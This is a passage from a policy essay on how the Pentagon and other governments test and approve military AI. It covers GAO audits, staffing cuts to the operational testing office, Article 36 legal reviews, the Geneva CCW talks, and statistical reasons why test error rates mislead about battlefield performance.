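Six of the ten respondents said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not. Reviews are meant to find risks, so the six answers are not in themselves a bad sign. The other four are harder to interpret, because those systems may be harmless or the projects may be too new for anyone to have looked. KJZZ quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, as saying that some of the projects were at an early stage.

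Seven of the ten respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. Monitoring is very important for a target-recognition model because its error rate can change with the season, the terrain or the enemy's habits. If nobody compares the model's labels with what was there, a unit may learn about the change only after hitting the wrong targets. Senior review requires monitoring for autonomous weapons, but the tenets only encourage it for decision-support systems. It is understandable that a team with an early prototype does not know, but engineers need to decide fairly soon because a system that keeps no record of its outputs is difficult to monitor later.

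News reports disagree about what four of the respondents said. KJZZ reported that four officials said the requirements for their projects weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", while EconoTimes reported that four respondents said no requirements for their case matched the tenets. A reader could take the first version to mean that the requirements contradicted the tenets. The second suggests only that nobody had written requirements with the tenets in mind. The words KJZZ quoted don't include "weren't", so they fit both versions. The milder reading seems more likely, because one of the six tenets is that officials should build responsible AI into the requirements for new systems, and a survey about the tenets would naturally cover whether they had done so.

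Under either reading, none of the four officials said that their systems were unsafe or that anyone had broken a rule. The gap still affects what gets tested, because testers check systems against requirements. If a targeting program is not required to show an operator the confidence level for a label, testers have no particular reason to check whether it does.

### Unfinished plans and empty posts

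GAO also looked at the central offices meant to help the components. Military Times reports that 29 of the Pathway's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026, about four years after the Pentagon published the plan. The count is a rough measure because the efforts vary in difficulty. One of the first that the components completed was to name or hire someone to lead their work on responsible AI, which is much easier than building a tool that tests a model.

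The Responsible AI Division, part of the Chief Digital and AI Office, had authority to employ ten people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In August 2025 the Pentagon had moved oversight of the whole AI office from the deputy secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose Barrier Removal Board can now waive requirements.

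The division also runs the Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are meant to share information. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a contribution to government-wide guidance on AI risk. During the gap, four components had problems that they thought collaboration would have eased. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) describes two of them: the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its part of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to get other components' practices while setting up its own governance system. The council now meets again, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

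It is uncertain how much harm the seven empty posts and the council's absence did. The division and the council give advice and share methods, while the components build their own systems and carry out most of the plan. The vacancies do not necessarily mean that tests were skipped, and GAO did not trace any wrong target to the council's absence. However, six of the ten components said that shared resources and good practices would make it easier for them to apply the tenets.

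Hegseth would probably not be persuaded. In a speech at SpaceX in January, he complained that the Pentagon runs on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". That is a fair complaint about committees in general, but it does not fit the working council well. The end of the council's meetings did not speed up the Air Force, whose officials had to work out for themselves what others might have told them in an afternoon. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI ought to mean the same thing as AI that works in operations.

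GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. Its agreement is weak evidence that it will act soon. Legis1 reports that the Pentagon had 1,567 open GAO recommendations in the summer of 2026, of which GAO ranked 53 as priorities. The priority list had shrunk from 79 a year earlier, but the Pentagon had carried out only 17 of those. GAO stopped treating another 16 as priorities and added seven new ones.

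GAO therefore also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on earlier recommendations. One was to define which organisations are responsible for working together on AI. Another was to assign someone to identify the department's AI workforce, with a timeline. FEDweek had earlier reported that the Pentagon had assigned nobody to take the remaining steps, such as marking AI jobs in its personnel databases. Members of both parties have made similar complaints. The Republican congressman Don Bacon said at a hearing in May 2025 that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". In September 2026, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were increasingly worried about agencies putting adoption and experimentation ahead of governance.

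Later audits may be hard to compare with this one because the Pentagon has changed its definition of responsible AI. GAO notes that under the January strategy, the term means using models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. A component could meet that definition without doing any monitoring.

### Test policies for weapons

In December 2025, GAO published an audit of the Pentagon's test policies for weapons of all kinds. It compared them with four practices that it regards as leading ones in product development, which Breaking Defense's *To field weapons quicker Pentagon should improve testing and evaluation process* (2025) lists. They are easy to picture for a small attack drone that recognises vehicles:

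- *Involve testers early.* Testers help to plan the programme, so they can object to an unmeasurable requirement before the maker has built anything.
- *Test iteratively.* The maker tests each version, fixes it and tests again, instead of saving everything for one large trial at the end.
- *Use digital twins and threads.* A digital twin is a virtual copy of the drone that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. A digital thread links the records of its design, testing and use, so that an engineer can trace a failure in the field back to a particular version of the software.
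- *Get feedback from users repeatedly.* Soldiers try successive versions and report what confuses them.

GAO found that the Pentagon's policies did not fully reflect these practices and made 13 recommendations to the department and the services. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The first was to require both developmental and operational testers to contribute to a programme's acquisition strategy, the document that sets out how the Pentagon will develop and buy the weapon. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in 2026.

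According to MeriTalk, GAO found parts of the practices in the rules for software and for urgent needs, but they were largely missing from the rules for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route that is supposed to produce a prototype or a fielded weapon within five years. Major programmes and the middle tier account for most of the Pentagon's spending on weapons. It is slightly surprising that the urgent route did not have the weakest rules. But GAO compared policies, and officials under pressure can still waive or postpone tests even when a policy encourages frequent testing and user feedback.

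GAO recommends involving testers more partly because it expects weapons to arrive sooner that way. If a tester finds in the first month that a drone's camera cannot see through rain, the maker can avoid redesigning it in the third year. The history of the middle tier supports this view, because programmes that started quickly did not reliably finish quickly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the tier between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. Of eight such programmes still on that route, seven had technology that needed further development. Some programmes were ending without anything that troops could use.

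The July assessment also found that the Pentagon had not yet fully carried out GAO's recommendations on testing and related policies. Most programmes reported using feedback from the people who would operate the weapon, but few had a digital twin that fully met GAO's standard. The assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, including submarines, bombers and satellites. It is therefore better evidence of how the department tests expensive hardware than of how it tests a cheap drone with a new recognition model, which may never qualify for the assessment.

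### Tests of purchased AI

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from companies, so what testers can do depends partly on the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including four purchases by the Pentagon. GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. As with the October survey, the sample does not allow conclusions about all purchases.

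GAO found that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, including which testing requirements to put into a contract. According to GAO, the agencies' policies did not require this, so officials were not prepared to share what they had learned. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* overstates GAO's finding by describing the policies as barring the collection of lessons.

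Suppose an Army unit buys a program that finds vehicles in satellite pictures, and discovers a year later that the contract gives it no right to test new versions on its own pictures. If the Army has recorded the mistake, the Navy's lawyers can add a clause securing that right when the Navy buys a similar program from another company. Otherwise the Navy may make the same mistake.

Two buying practices that GAO describes make such clauses more important. In some cases a company offered an AI product to an agency that had not set any requirements for AI, which leaves testers with no agreed standard for judging the product. Agencies also buy AI as a service, where the company supplies the outputs continuously. Unless the contract forbids it, the company might change the model after the agency has tested it. k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast* lists testing and continuous evaluation among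 the challenges that agencies reported to GAO, along with access to experts and purchasing schedules that do not match the pace of AI development.

The auditors chose the Pentagon's four cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Unlike most federal agencies, the Pentagon does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses. An earlier GAO report, from 2022, found that the department's first inventory left out classified activities. Without a complete list, nobody outside the Pentagon can draw a random sample of its AI systems, so auditors have to rely on hand-picked cases.

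### The operational testing office

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not want to rely only on the services' judgements of weapons they wanted to buy. The services' own test organisations still run most of the trials. The director's office approves test plans, watches the trials, analyses the data and sends its own assessment to Congress and the secretary. Staff called action officers each follow a group of programmes. A good action officer knows, for example, that a trial of a drone's target recognition proves little if every decoy stood in the open at noon, and can press for a harder trial before the service has spent its money.

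In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Press reports at the time put the earlier total at 94 people, so the office lost about half its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a larger figure, nearly 100 civilian posts, which may include vacant ones.

In his order, Hegseth justified the cut by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work in the office. He said this work slowed the delivery of weapons and estimated that the cut would save about $300 million a year. Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless.

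GAO examined the effects a year later, in June 2026. According to Breaking Defense, GAO found that the cuts limit both how many weapons the office can oversee and how closely. Action officers have taken on more programmes, programmes in kinds of warfare they do not know well, or both. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Troops can often work around a fault, but only if they know about it. For example, a commander who knows that a drone confuses tractors with armoured vehicles at dusk can keep it on the ground then.

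The Pentagon's claim of redundancy has some merit, because the services do run the trials and having a second set of officials review the same data adds time and expense. But the second review exists because the first reviewers work for the organisation that wants the weapon. Removing it saves the most time in cases where the two groups would have disagreed. GAO's warning concerns a risk. Showing how many faults the smaller office misses would require comparing the faults found before and after the cut, which is difficult because undocumented faults are hard to count.

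AI adds to the office's work at an awkward time. Software updates require new tests, and the office's 2024 manual lacks procedures for generative AI, which specialists still have to write. An action officer who has spent a career on ship defences can learn to judge a recognition model, but learning takes time and is hard to do while covering several additional programmes. When testers miss a fault, the next chance to find it usually comes after a strike, and the Pentagon has also cut the civilian-protection teams that help to examine what went wrong.

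## Reviews in other countries and at the UN

Most countries publish far less than the United States about how they approve weapons that use AI. Many of them are bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of new weapons. This requirement is the closest thing to an international rule on what must happen before a weapon is fielded, but it leaves nearly all the details to each government.

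### What Article 36 requires

A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does chemical weapons, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets at all. They then look for particular uses that would be unlawful. For example, they might rule out sending a drone that attacks vehicles over a road that farmers use.

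The article sets no maximum rate of false positives and prescribes no tests, so the lawyers depend on whatever results the testers give them. If every trial took place in clear weather, the lawyers have no basis for approving the drone's use in fog. Each government reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result, and no outside body checks it.

Goussac and Boulanin (2026) write in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that only a limited number of states must conduct the reviews. But researchers from Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security told diplomats in Geneva in September that most states have a legal duty to do so, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*,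 2026). The protocol's membership supports the researchers' claim, since more than 170 states have joined, though the United States, Israel and Turkey have not.

In practice, the parties fall well short of their duty to conduct reviews. Only a small minority have made a standing review procedure public, and nobody has an exact count because states do not have to report what they do. Ukraine's delegate in Geneva said that some parties have no procedure, while some states outside the protocol have effective ones.

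### Updates, and software that only proposes targets

The protocol does not define "new". This matters little for an artillery shell, which stays the same for decades after its review, but a recognition model may change every two weeks. Suppose a drone mistakes 1 per cent of tractors for armoured vehicles when the lawyers approve it, and each of the year's 26 updates raises that error rate by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody would call any single update a new weapon. By the end of the year the drone mistakes 3.6 per cent of tractors, but its approval still rests on the original 1 per cent.

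Diplomats in Geneva tried to close this gap with a clause on reviewing changes to existing weapons. The United Nations transcript shows them arguing over whether it should cover "substantial" or "material" changes to how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The British delegate preferred "material", which weapons lawyers already use, and the chair adopted it. Other delegations wanted to drop the clause. An official has to judge each update under either word, and the drone with the tractors would probably escape review. Testers would detect the accumulated change if they compared each version with the one the lawyers approved, instead of with the previous version.

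The protocol does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare" either, and Goussac and Boulanin point out that some military AI may fall outside all of these terms. A program that ranks buildings for a strike damages nothing by itself, so a government can treat it as ordinary software. Its lawyers would then review the bomb but not the program that proposed the target. The law of war still governs the officer who approves the strike, but this helps only if the officer has the time and information to check the proposal.

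The Geneva talks also left out decision-support systems. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's working draft, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target", and decision-support systems don't engage targets.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has joined the protocol, so its lawyers must review a new weapon before forces use it. A Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 adds rules on safe and responsible practice for every defence project that includes AI. According to Goussac and Boulanin, each command has since named a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that the command has the right processes and policies. That duty is different from a power to refuse a particular weapon. The ministry's science laboratory also has a stronger role in assessing whether a company's offer is workable and what risks it carries.

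In November 2025 the ministry began a pilot called the AI Model Arena, developed with the British company Advai. It tests competing models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Before signing a contract, officials can compare how models handle the conditions the benchmarks cover, for example whether they lose track of vehicles in rain.

The ministry is also trying to buy faster. Under its 2024 procurement model, equipment programmes should take at most five years and digital ones at most three. The ministry delivers a minimum usable version first and improves it with experience, "rather than waiting for a 100% solution". The model has experts challenge each programme at the start, but it does not cover how the commitments on responsible AI apply to the quicker schedule, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether the minimum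 version of a targeting program must come with proof that it works at night.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that British officials were also weighing whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. It did not report a decision. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That may well be true of some adversaries, but it is no reason to expect British weapons to pick the right targets without a human. Jamming is a better argument for the change, because a drone that has lost its radio link must either choose its own target or give up the attack.

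Three months later in Geneva, the British delegate supported legal reviews and the sharing of review methods between states. The delegate also asked that the text require simulations only "when necessary" and call for weapons to be "sufficiently" predictable. The second change is reasonable, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but someone would have to say how much is sufficient. The ministry does not publish its legal reviews of individual weapons, so outsiders cannot see how much predictability its lawyers consider sufficient.

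### Ukraine

Ukraine has the strongest reason to approve weapons quickly. Goussac and Boulanin note that an advantage from new AI can disappear within months as the enemy develops countermeasures. By the time a drone passes a year-long trial, the enemy may already have learned to defeat it.

Ukraine's government set up Brave1 in April 2023 to connect companies with the armed forces and to speed up research and operational testing. Its online marketplace lists more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones, ground robots and surveillance software, and military units buy from it directly. A product must reportedly pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 funds or markets it. Reviewers check it against Ukrainian law, the law of war and standards compatible with NATO's.

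The reviewers can presumably keep a product out of the catalogue, and units can stop buying products that disappoint them. But units notice more easily when a drone fails under jamming than when it attacks the wrong vehicles. How the reviewers work is largely secret, and there is no public figure for how many products they have rejected. The digital ministry said in a 2024 white paper that it did not intend to propose regulation of AI in defence, because the country needs rapid innovation.

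Even so, Ukraine defended some of the stricter wording in Geneva. Its delegate argued for simulations that reproduce the actual circumstances of use, for reviews of modified weapons, and for "must" instead of "should" in the clauses on biased data. The delegate called the demand for predictable and reliable weapons "ordinary common sense", because anyone responsible for using a weapon wants it to work as expected. Ukraine was at war and evidently did not think these clauses would cripple its forces. Without details of the Brave1 review, though, outsiders cannot tell whether Ukraine's own approvals meet the standard its diplomats supported.

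### Israel, China and Russia

None of these three governments has published an equivalent of the American directive, which names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot say with confidence which tests come before approval or who can refuse it.

Israel is not a party to the protocol, so it has no duty under Article 36, though the law of war still applies to its attacks. Goussac and Boulanin write that Israel relied extensively on AI to plan and conduct operations in Gaza. Public information about that software comes mostly from what happened after it was used, with much less about the approvals beforehand.

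China and Russia have both joined the protocol and must conduct reviews. The best public evidence about China comes from its military's procurement requests. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes an analysis by Georgetown University researchers of thousands of these requests since 2022. The military is developing prototypes that would identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Procurement requests show what a military hopes suppliers can build, but give little indication of how well the results worked or whether a legal reviewer objected.

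In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate says that existing law already covers these weapons and that there are no convincing arguments for new restrictions. The delegate accepts that humans must control the weapons but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of control. Russia does not publish its methods, so other governments would have to rely on its assurances.

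An army that is secretive about testing may still test its weapons, because every army has a practical interest in weapons that do not attack its own soldiers. That interest does less to protect civilians on the other side of the front.

### How faster procurement keeps or loses its checks

Goussac and Boulanin studied how governments buy military AI faster, using Ukraine, Britain and the United States as cases. They read public documents, interviewed procurement officials and other experts, and held a closed workshop. They found three methods, each of which can preserve or remove a check.

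Some governments talk to companies before they write requirements. This gives officials an early chance to ask whether they need AI at all, or whether a cheaper sensor would do the job. The practice fails when a company shapes the requirement around its existing product, because the product will then pass any test based on that requirement.

Governments also field a basic version of an AI system and improve it in stages. This can work if a named official is responsible for each release and hears from the people who tested it. If nobody is responsible, the engineer may assume a lawyer has reviewed the update, while the lawyer assumes it was too minor to need a review.

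The last method is to get assurance in new ways, for example from the supplier or a private evaluator. Goussac and Boulanin warn that demanding assurance from a supplier is different from verifying it. To verify it, a government needs access to the system and either its own experts or an evaluator it trusts. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and confidence thresholds. Contracts can also require suppliers to hand over the documents that legal reviewers need and to allow for new assessments as the system changes.

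Goussac and Boulanin's American example is Replicator, a Pentagon initiative from August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It used a type of agreement that avoids the lengthy standard purchasing regulations. The Pentagon said its policies on autonomous weapons and ethical AI still applied. Goussac and Boulanin found that public documents did not explain how officials would apply them on so short a schedule, so outsiders cannot tell whether the checks were still carried out.

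The study does not compare the error rates of systems that governments bought quickly with those of systems they bought slowly, and its three countries are illustrations, not a representative sample. It makes a good case that much of the delay in procurement comes from paperwork and fixed sequences of decisions, which governments can cut without testing less. But it is too optimistic in suggesting that governments need not see responsible procurement as an additional burden, because independent testers cost money and some trials, such as those in snow, have to wait for the right season.

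### The summits on responsible military AI

Governments have tried to agree on common principles at a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. China endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but abstained at the second, in Seoul in 2024. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed in Seoul.

The third summit took place in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its declaration, Pathways to Action, according to Hiebert. The United States, China, Russia and Israel declined. The declaration was meant to put the earlier summits' principles into practice. It drew on a report by a commission of experts, who wanted humans to be responsible at every stage, from design and testing to use, and AI to be barred from authorising a nuclear strike.

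These summit declarations are voluntary, so signing would not have given anyone the legal power to halt an American or Chinese weapon. But the American refusal was a change of position, since the United States had signed a similar document in 2024 and led its own political declaration on military AI in 2023. It came a few weeks after the Pentagon's January strategy made speed the top priority.

### The Geneva talks

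The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. On the final day, the group's chair explained that its description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose, so a manufacturer could not avoid the description by calling the autonomous mode a backup. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have selected and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses, much as the American directive does.

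Many delegations supported the draft at the start of September. Austria later complained in the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. It describes American and Russian diplomats revising the draft for nearly 15 hours on the last day, with the cameras off and civil society observers outside. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had.

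Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final text, which the group adopted by consensus.

| Provision | Outcome in September | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons must be predictable and reliable | Removed | IANS and Human Rights Watch |
| Weapons must be explainable and traceable | Removed | Human Rights Watch |
| Humans must review targets identified by AI before an attack | Removed | IANS, from the Post |
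| Ethical considerations | Removed | IANS and Human Rights Watch |
| References to design and development | Removed | Human Rights Watch |
| Compliance with the law requires human control and judgement | Kept | Human Rights Watch |
| Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law | Kept | Human Rights Watch |

The evidence that the wording on reliability was dropped is therefore strong, but the only evidence that human review was removed from the text is the Post's reporting. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text, but does not say which state removed which clause.

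Neither government answered the Post's questions, so their reasons for these deletions are not public, though their general positions offer some clues. On 3 September the American delegate said that the text must state legal principles accurately and make clear when something is not a legal principle, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair noted that some delegations did not regard terms in the disputed paragraph as agreed terms in the law of war. Both governments had earlier raised similar objections to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States called it a new term that the law does not require, and Russia called it subjective, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

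The legal objection has some merit. Even the British delegate, who did not oppose the ideas, said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", which would have made the standard easier to accept. The researchers from Utrecht and the Asia-Pacific Institute answered that the law already depends on predictability. A commander must take precautions and weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, and cannot do either without some idea of what the weapon will hit.

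The objection is less convincing as a complete explanation. The Pentagon's own ethical principles call for AI that is traceable and reliable, so Washington can hardly object to those ideas. It may object to making them international, because the Pentagon could not rewrite a treaty as it can its own principles. The clause on human review raises a more practical difficulty. Read literally, it would forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically at an incoming missile, which navies have allowed for decades. Negotiators could have written an exception for such defences instead of deleting the clause.

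The final text kept part of the substance of the removed words. The chair told the preparatory meeting that it still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A government could use this to argue that forces need test results for fog or jamming before they use a weapon in those conditions. But a tester who wants to hold back an unreliable drone would have found an explicit reliability requirement much easier to cite.

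The text is not binding. Turkey put on record that the word "must" in it reflects only the obligations each state already has, and that states outside Additional Protocol I would conduct legal reviews according to their own duties. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey also objected to any reading that would oblige states to share source code or training data, which outside testers would often need to find out why a model had confused two kinds of vehicle.

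### The November review conference

The convention's parties met again in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

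The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding agreement "is still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

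The new mandate requires the group to produce an instrument rather than only hold more discussions. It does not suspend any weapon in the meantime, and the consensus rule will let the same governments remove the same clauses again. InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers therefore want states to prepare for negotiations outside the convention. Governments took that route to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could write stricter tests and human approval into such a treaty without US or Russian agreement, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of both earlier bans.

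## Why test error rates do not carry over to the battlefield

Senior officials, legal reviewers and commanders rely on error rates that testers measured before a system reached them. Those rates can be correct and still poorly predict how often the system will pick wrong targets in war, largely for arithmetic reasons.

### Rare targets

Suppose a recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time, both on targets and on everything else. It examines 10,000 objects near the front, where one in five is a target. It labels 1,900 of the 2,000 targets as targets, along with 400 of the 8,000 other objects, so about 83 per cent of its target labels are right. It then examines 10,000 objects on a road further back, where only one in a hundred is a target. There it labels 95 of the 100 targets as targets, along with 495 of the 9,900 other objects, so only about 16 per cent of its target labels are right.

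The share of real targets among the objects is the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of non-targets that the system labels as targets, then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

*Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) derives the same relationship for software that looks for damaged buildings. Of the four common measures it examines, only recall does not depend on the base rate.

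Now suppose that smoke and jamming lower both of the recogniser's figures from 95 to 85 per cent.

| Accuracy on targets and non-targets (invented) | Base rate | Right labels per 10,000 objects | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 5 | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 85% | 1 in 5 | 1,700 | 1,200 | 59% |
| 95% | 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 85% | 1 in 100 | 85 | 1,485 | 5% |

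A ten-point drop in accuracy, from 95 to 85 per cent, triples the number of wrong labels. For the recogniser to be as reliable on the quiet road as it was near the front, it would have to mislabel about 0.2 per cent of non-targets instead of 5 per cent.

Testers can easily miss this, because a test range has plenty of targets. If half the vehicles on the range are tanks, the recogniser's precision there is 95 per cent. Commanders can partly control the base rate by sending a drone only where scouts have just seen a column of tanks. But if the report is two hours old and the tanks have left, the drone will be looking at farm traffic, and most of its tank labels will be wrong even though nothing is wrong with its camera or software.

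The American Patriot air-defence system had this problem in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, or more than 4,000 flights for every missile. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles, but they also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. The software was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust it, which would have suited the heavy missile attacks that planners expected. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board estimated that they had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. At three million sightings, an error rate of one in a million would produce about three mistakes.

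Searches for individual people have even lower base rates. *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, leaked slides from the US National Security Agency, describes a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. In one test the model wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of ordinary phones and missed half the couriers. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) puts the false alarms at about 99,000 people. More training data cut the false-alarm rate to 0.008 per cent, which would still be 4,400 phones. With a hypothetical 100 couriers to find, the improved model would flag 50 of them, and about 99 per cent of its flags would be wrong. The test had only seven known couriers, so the miss rate is based on three or four people.

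Analysts could rank the phones and look only at the top of the list instead of acting on every flag. Of the first 500 phones, 21 were ones the agency had already singled out for surveillance. The slides do not show that the results led to strikes. Still, a rate with two zeros after the decimal point is easy to mistake for a safe one. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that people who build alarms for computer networks still make this mistake, two decades after a warning in a well-known paper.

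### How many clean trials are enough

A system with a low error rate can pass a short test by luck. If it fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make such a result less than 5 per cent likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rules out values above roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small. After 30 trials without a failure, testers can therefore conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 10 per cent. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

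The error rate depends on whether a trial is one object or one flight. If a drone examines 500 objects on each flight and mislabels one in 1,000, about 39 per cent of its flights will include at least one wrong label.

Drug-safety specialists use the 3/*n* rule to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups of patients. It can be applied to weather conditions in the same way. If a drone completed 3,000 flights without a failure but only 60 of them were in snow, its failure rate in snow could still be as high as 5 per cent (3/60).

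The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), at least some doubt about independence is warranted in many situations. Three thousand flights over one range in July, for example, share the same soil and light, and probably the same few dozen vehicles. Suppose the testers fly 100 times a day for 30 days, and the results within a day have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the 3,000 flights by 1 + 99 × 0.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 275 independent flights. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. The July flights also provide no evidence about performance in snow.

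*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related difficulty with self-driving cars. Engineers often deliberately test dangerous scenarios, which can be a good way to find faults. But they can work out a failure rate for real use from the results only if they know how often each scenario occurs there (the operational profile). Suppose a drone fails on 1 per cent of flights in clear air and 10 per cent in smoke. A test split evenly between the two gives a failure rate of 5.5 per cent, but a unit that flies through smoke four times out of five should expect 8.2 per cent.

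A car maker can estimate how often it rains in Phoenix, but an army has more trouble predicting the conditions its systems will face (the operational profile) because the enemy helps to choose them. For example, once enemy troops notice that drones miss them in smoke, they will make more smoke.

### Updates

Even 3,000 clean trials apply to only one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the version in use. Past trends can give some confidence in a new version, but each version still needs some testing of its own because reliability does not always improve. If a drone's maker updates it every two weeks, supporting a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000 from scratch for each version would take 78,000 clean trials a year.

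An updated model can score better on average and still fail on cases the older version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of small language models. On one set of programming tasks, the older versions solved between 121 and 296 problems, and their successors got 17 to 40 of those wrong. No single warning sign reliably predicted which answers an update would break. Target recognisers are different models, but image classifiers have the same problem. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), such reversals are most likely when developers add new classes, as they would to make a drone recognise a new armoured car.

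Testers should rerun thousands of stored pictures on each new version, which takes very little time. This catches many cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, but the pictures show the war as it was last season. Developers who keep seeing the scores may also end up tuning the model to that set.

Some systems change without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. The agent stores its own guesses alongside the observations, and what it stores affects what it does later. Its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts anyone to test the agent again.

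### New uniforms, snow and decoys

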